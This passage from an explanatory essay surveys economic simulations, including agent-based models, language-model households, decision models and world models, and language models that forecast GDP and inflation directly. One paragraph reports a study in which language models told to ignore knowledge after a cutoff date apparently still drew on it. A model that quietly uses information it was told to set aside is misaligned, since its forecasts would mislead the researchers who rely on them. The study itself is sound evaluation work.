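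At least one parameter may also rely on information from after the forecast date. Hommes and Poledna base the limits on bank lending partly on Basel III, which regulators agreed in 2010 in response to the crisis, and use the same limits for every starting quarter. A forecast made in 2006 could not have used those rules, though this may not matter much if firms' own debts were what held back lending.

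This makes the good fit to two past slumps weaker evidence for the credit loop. The loop could still be right, and economists had described similar loops long before 2008.

### No forecasts made in advance

Publishing forecasts in advance would also settle most doubts about the accuracy tests. Each forecast would have to give the probability that GDP will fall over a stated period, because official recession dates come too late to be useful. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (2023) notes that dating a recession can take months or even years. The modellers would have to publish a forecast every quarter, even when they expect nothing unusual, so that anyone could count the false alarms. One country has too few recessions for such a test, so they would need to run the model for many countries.

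None of the groups with whole-economy simulations seems to have published such forecasts for 2024 to 2026, so there is nothing to compare with what happened. In February 2026, Poledna and colleagues wrote that they had successfully applied these models to crises including the financial crisis, the pandemic, inflation and tariffs. Their simulation of Austria runs from 2019 to 2024, but it leaves out the pandemic and serves as a baseline for studying a large wave of migration.

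Austria's GDP shrank in both 2023 and 2024, with no lockdown or banking crash to feed into the model. A forecast published at the end of 2022 would have been a good test of whether the model its builders know best could predict an ordinary recession.

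## Language models as simulated households and firms

In every simulation described so far, the agents follow rules, most of which modellers wrote by hand. Lucas's objection to statistical models, that people change their behaviour when policy changes, applies equally to agent-based models with fixed rules. Since 2023, researchers have tried replacing the rules with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can respond to a description of a policy that no rule covers.

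### Rules that go out of date

If a government announces in October that the tax on new cars will double in January, many people who planned to buy a car next year will buy one in December. Households in the Austrian model can't do this, because they spend a fixed share of their income and form their expectations from past figures. The simulation would miss both the rise in car sales in December and the fall in January.

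A DSGE model handles the announcement by working out everyone's best response to it. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say such models give consistent answers about new policies but may miss sudden crises and the habits of real people. Farmer illustrates the assumption of perfect responses with two games. Children soon learn never to lose at noughts and crosses, so a model of perfect players describes them well, but nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, which seems closer to managing a household's finances over forty years.

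People also react to published forecasts, unlike the weather. Suppose an economy would shrink by 1% if nobody published a forecast, and the government answers any forecast below 2% with spending that raises growth by half the shortfall. If an institute forecasts −1%, the government adds 1.5 points and the economy grows by 0.5%. A forecast of 0% would have come true, because the government would have added 1 point. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-fulfilling forecast exists under fairly general conditions, but to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react.

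DSGE models include this reaction because their agents expect what the model forecasts. Agents in the Austrian model make their own AR(1) forecasts and do not use the simulation's forecast. A modeller could feed each forecast back to the agents and rerun the simulation until the forecast stopped changing. In the example, successive runs would give −1%, 0.5%, −0.25% and 0.125%, approaching 0%.

Farmer replies to Lucas that some rules of behaviour still hold when policy changes. People will keep copying one another and learning by trial and error, and banks follow whatever regulations are in force, so a modeller can update the rule along with the regulation. For other decisions, he suggests giving the agents a learning algorithm, training them under the old policy and again under the new one, and assuming that they switch habits when the policy changes.

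Farmer admits that this reply has a weakness, because the modeller has to pick one of many learning algorithms. An algorithm that learns too well would behave like the perfect optimisers he objects to. The sudden switch is also doubtful, since real households may take years to notice a new pension rule. Farmer mentions language models as a way to make agents that imitate people instead of looking for the best choice.

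### A household run by a language model

Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, built the first well-known economy of this kind. It has 100 households, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each household has a profile with a name, an age and a job. Ages and wages match those of Americans in 2018.
2. The program describes the household's situation in ordinary English, including its expected wage, last month's spending and tax, its savings, the price of goods and the interest rate.
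3. The language model also receives its exchange from the previous month. Every quarter it writes a short reflection on the economy, which it can use later.
4. It replies with two numbers between 0 and 1, for the household's willingness to work and the share of its savings and income that it wants to spend.
5. Ordinary code then does the accounting. It decides by a weighted coin toss who works, pays wages, collects taxes, shares the revenue equally and sells the goods.

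One of the households belongs to Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York who expects to earn $84,145 this month and has $12,456 in savings. After tax and his share of the redistributed revenue, he would have about $74,700. If the language model replied 0.66, he would try to spend 66% of that, or about $49,300, which buys 363 units of goods at $135.82 each.

Prices and wages respond to shortages. If households want 20,000 units and only 16,000 are available, the shortfall is 20%. The price then rises by a random amount of up to a tenth of the shortfall, or 2%, and wages rise by up to 1%. Once a year, a bank sets the interest rate by a Taylor rule, as in the Austrian model.

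The modeller doesn't have to write a rule for how savings, taxes or a price rise affect spending. A simulated household could even react to next January's car tax if the program mentioned it. However, the language model's reactions come from its training and may differ from people's. Li and colleagues say that their agents still need more realistic responses to subtle changes in policy, which is what Lucas's objection is about.

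Over 20 simulated years, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, and unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%. Wages grew more slowly when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve), with a correlation of −0.62. Output growth was lower when unemployment was rising (Okun's law), with a correlation of −0.92.

The second pattern is weak evidence, because it follows almost directly from the accounting. Each working household produces 168 units a month, so output falls whenever fewer households work. The model has no firms, so nobody loses a job against their will, and "unemployment" is the share of households that didn't work that month. The Phillips curve is better evidence, because it depended on the language model cutting spending when times were bad. Simulations with hand-written rules got it wrong, but Li and colleagues had taken those rules from models of more complex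 economies and run them in this simple one.

Li and colleagues also added a sentence about the Covid-19 national emergency to each monthly description from March 2020 on. Simulated unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, though the numbers didn't match. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, was trained partly on text written after the pandemic began, so it may have been reproducing accounts of 2020.

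Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, added firms, separate stores for long-term and short-term memories, and an index of each agent's confidence in the economy:

new index = λ · old index + (1 − λ) · latest reading

The language model supplies the latest reading, and λ, the weight on the previous index, is between 0.8 and 0.95. With λ at 0.9, an agent with an index of 0.5 and a latest reading of −0.5 ends up at 0.4, so one bad quarter lowers the index only slightly. Agents with a high index spend more and work less. Removing the memories or the index made simulated unemployment fluctuate more.

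*EconAI* reproduces the Phillips curve too, with a correlation of −0.52. Liu and colleagues report that *EconAgent* failed at least one of the two pattern tests, although Li and colleagues had reported that it passed both. Liu and colleagues used a newer language model, which may explain the difference. *Shachi* (2025) runs *EconAgent* with several language models and finds that the simulated economies behave differently. Modellers therefore face a problem similar to the one Farmer admits to for learning algorithms, because they have to choose a language model and the wording of its instructions.

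These results match patterns that economists have known for decades and that textbooks in the language models' training data describe, but none of them is a forecast. Li and colleagues say that their results are confined to such patterns and that accurate forecasts remain a goal.

### Decision models as stand-ins for people

Language models also tend to repeat the typical answer when they simulate people. Di Domenico and colleagues found that adding agents to the Austrian model didn't improve its forecasts, probably because the agents were so alike. Using a language model to simulate more households may fail to improve forecasts for the same reason.

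Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested an alternative in November 2026. A decision model is a newer type of AI that receives a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They compared 10 decision models with 8 language models in three settings where they knew what people had chosen:

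| Setting | Closer to the spread of human answers | Closer to the typical human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on how households would react if future earnings rose or fell by 10% | Leading decision models | About equal |
| Five economic games about sharing, trust and risk | Leading decision models, in 79 of 80 comparisons | Language models |
| Job applicants' choice between standard and flexible work at different wages | Leading decision models | Not compared |

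The "leading" decision models are the four with the highest scores on a general index of decision-making. In the survey and the games, the other six generally came no closer to the spread of human answers than random picking did, though Luna Decisions did as well as the leading four in the survey. In the spending survey, most of the language models were further from the spread of human answers than random picking, which spreads answers evenly over all seven options.

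The job choices show why the spread matters in a simulation. Suppose half of all applicants would take a home-working job that pays $2 an hour less than an office job, and 40% would still take it at $3 less. The leading decision models reproduced this kind of gradual decline. The language models tended to choose one job every time until the wage gap reached some point, then switch to the other. In a simulated economy, a small change in wages across that point would move nearly all the workers at once.

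Both types were more attentive than people. In the original experiment, between 25% and 30% of the applicants apparently chose at random, and the researchers removed this effect before comparing the curves. The AI models were trained after the studies were published, so they may have seen the results. Saxena and colleagues tested single decisions, so it is unknown whether a simulation built on decision models would forecast better.

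The leading decision models were about ten times as fast as the fastest language model, and some were over a hundred times cheaper than the most expensive language models. Saxena and colleagues estimate that a simulation with 10,000 agents and 50 periods would cost $3 to $9 with the cheapest of the four and take 4.5 to 13.5 hours. With two of the larger language models, it would cost $400 to $600 and take one to four days.

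Even the lower price is high for forecasting, because modellers average many runs. The Austrian model has about 9.4 million agents and simulates twelve quarters 500 times. If every agent made one decision a quarter, a single forecast would cost roughly $340,000 to $1 million. With one simulated agent for every 1,000 real ones, as in the Oxford model, the forecast would cost at most $1,000 but take at least three weeks at the speed in the estimate.

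### Economic world models

In *Economic World Model*, also from November 2026, Mi, Ming and colleagues went further towards a forecast. They define an economic world model as an agent's internal picture of how an economy works, which it can use to test a decision before making it. The idea comes from robotics and game-playing AI, where a program may simulate the result of a move before acting.

Mi and colleagues' first version simulates the United States. Its households are neural networks, but not language models. They were trained on repeated interviews with the same American households from 2014 to 2018 to predict how each household's spending and working hours would change. The Oxford team used a neural network only to choose its model's parameters. The simulated households interact with one firm, one bank and a government, which follow conventional economic equations. Mi and colleagues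 tried over 500 combinations of parameters for these equations and kept the one that best fitted 2015 to 2019.

The networks reproduced the spread of household spending well, with a 94.9% overlap between the simulated and real distributions in later years. But each prediction started from the household's actual earlier spending, which explains much of this agreement. The networks were much less accurate at predicting changes. Their error was only about 12% smaller than if every household's spending were assumed to change by the same amount, and for working hours it was 6% smaller. Lucas's objection concerns these changes, so the weaker result is the more relevant one.

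Mi and colleagues then ran the model from 2014 without correcting it and compared it with a theoretical model that Mark Gertler published in 1999. The errors for 2020 to 2024, in per cent for levels and percentage points for growth, are:

| RMSE | World model, level | Gertler, level | World model, growth | Gertler, growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.45 | 3.69 | 2.71 | 2.66 |
| Consumption | 7.27 | 30.23 | 3.82 | 3.65 |
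| Machines and buildings | 0.65 | 3.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The world model forecast levels better than Gertler's model, but was slightly worse on the growth of output and consumption, which forecasters mostly care about. Gertler designed his model to study government debt and pensions, and a model that misses the level of consumption by 30% is easy to beat. The comparison does not include an AR(1) or a VAR. Neither model forecast the slump of 2020.

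In a second test, Mi and colleagues restarted the model from each year's actual figures. Its forecast of American output in 2024, made a year ahead, was within 0.8% of the actual figure. Output grew by about 2.8% that year, so always forecasting 2% growth would have done about as well.

They also tried a conditional forecast of the pandemic. When they cut working hours to 92% of what households had planned for 2020 and then lifted the limit, simulated output fell by 3.3% and then grew by 5.2% in 2021. Actual growth that year was 6.1%. Simulated consumption recovered by 3.1%, compared with 8.5% in reality.

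Finally, a language model chose tax policies, either directly or after trying them out in the world model. The second method produced 10.3% higher GDP by 2025 in a scenario with an epidemic. The language model had practiced in the same simulation used to measure GDP, so the result shows that it learned to do well in the simulation but is little evidence about the effects of real taxes. Lucas's objection also applies here, because the simulated households keep the same trained networks whatever the government does.

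### Simulating the effects of AI

Forecasters of AI's effect on the economy have few past examples to learn from, so simulation is an obvious approach. *World 2030*, an exercise from the blog Strange Loop Canon, simulates the United States in six-month turns from late 2026 to late 2030. Nine groups, including AI companies, big employers, workers, banks and the Federal Reserve, choose their moves at the same time. A referee then settles conflicts using fixed accounting rules, such as how long it takes to build a power station.

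The exercise has three branches. The baseline has no shocks. In the second, insurers, regulators and courts begin in 2028 to accept automatic proofs that AI-written software is safe, which makes checking it much cheaper. In the third, funds that lend to companies stop investors from withdrawing their money in 2028, and Congress forbids bailouts.

| | Late 2026 | Baseline, 2030 | Automatic proofs, 2030 | Credit crunch, 2030 |
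|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Inflation | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Entry-level office hiring, 2026 = 100 | 100 | 61 | 58 | 64 |
| Workers' share of national income | 56.5% | 55.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |

These are scenarios, and nobody has attached a probability to any of them. Strange Loop Canon treats results that recur in all three branches, such as the fall of about 40% in entry-level office hiring, as "invariants". But the branches share a starting point and a set of rules, so their agreement may reflect those assumptions.

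The referee's rules give consumer digital goods a 5% weight in the price index and everything else 95%. In the baseline, digital prices fall by 3.6% a year and other prices rise by 2.93%, so inflation is 0.95 × 2.93 − 0.05 × 3.6 = 2.6%. Digital prices would have to fall by nearly 16% a year to bring inflation down to 2%. The finding that falling digital prices hardly reduce inflation therefore comes mostly from the 5% weight.

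Models of workers moving between occupations address a narrower question with more data. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Farmer and three co-authors published one in 2021, and Saxena and colleagues suggest testing decision models in it. The model links occupations in a network based on how often American workers have moved between them. The modeller enters a scenario in which automation reduces demand for some occupations and raises it for others. Workers who lose their jobs apply for vacancies in linked occupations, and the model tracks who is still unemployed.

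Suppose automation removes 100 jobs each for two kinds of clerk and creates 200 jobs elsewhere. The first group usually moves into an occupation with 180 vacancies, and everyone finds work. The second usually moves into one with only 20 vacancies, so 80 people remain unemployed while 80 jobs stay empty. An aggregate model would show equal numbers of jobs lost and created. In the real network, too, workers in two occupations with the same exposure to automation can have very different prospects. The network model can show where workers are likely to get stuck, but it needs an outside estimate of which jobs AI will replace.

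### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model can also forecast GDP or inflation directly, without a simulated economy. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the 2021 inflation that forecasters missed, cites work by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici in which a language model's inflation forecasts rivalled those of American professional forecasters. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes 2,368 invented experts, played by a language model, who answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the human experts'.

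In most of these tests, the language model's training data may already contain the answer. In the European test, only the six rounds from 2024 and 2025 covered a period after the model's training data ended. Researchers usually tell the model to ignore any information about later events. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models follow this instruction.

Eliseev and Seleznev gave language models figures for interest rates, growth and inflation from the spring of 2005, told them to use no knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the American interest rate in May 2006. One model gave the correct answer, 5.0%, and based its explanation on the Federal Reserve's behavior in the 1990s. They then repeated the question with the same figures but a date far in the future. A model that relied only on the figures would give the same range of answers both times, but none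 of the models they tested did.

They point out a second bias that would remain even if models followed their instructions. A language model has much more information about the politics and mood of 2005, because so many people have written about that year, than about the months since its training. Its accuracy on past dates therefore overstates how well it will forecast from today. Web search can fill only part of this gap.

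*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by testing four language models live for six months. The models searched the web and estimated 16 American indicators every hour until the official figures came out. The best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, on a score that gives more weight to figures that move share prices. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs that the models were copying the economists and found none. But the models estimated figures for the current or previous month or quarter, while the simulations forecast up to three years ahead.

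Professional forecasters are also a stronger benchmark than an AR(1). In *LGB+* (2026), which compares conventional models, machine learning and an AI model designed for time series, the forecasters did well both before and after the pandemic, except on inflation. A language model may be more useful for combining their forecasts. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) reports that one did this better than a simple average for the European survey, mainly for forecasts a year ahead, though its training data may also have included some of the outcomes.

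Nobody seems to have compared a language model's forecasts with those of the Austrian or Oxford simulation for the same quarters. A fair comparison would have to use quarters after the language model's release. Matching the Austrian test's 39 starting quarters with one-year forecasts would take more than ten years, and by then the language model would be long out of date.
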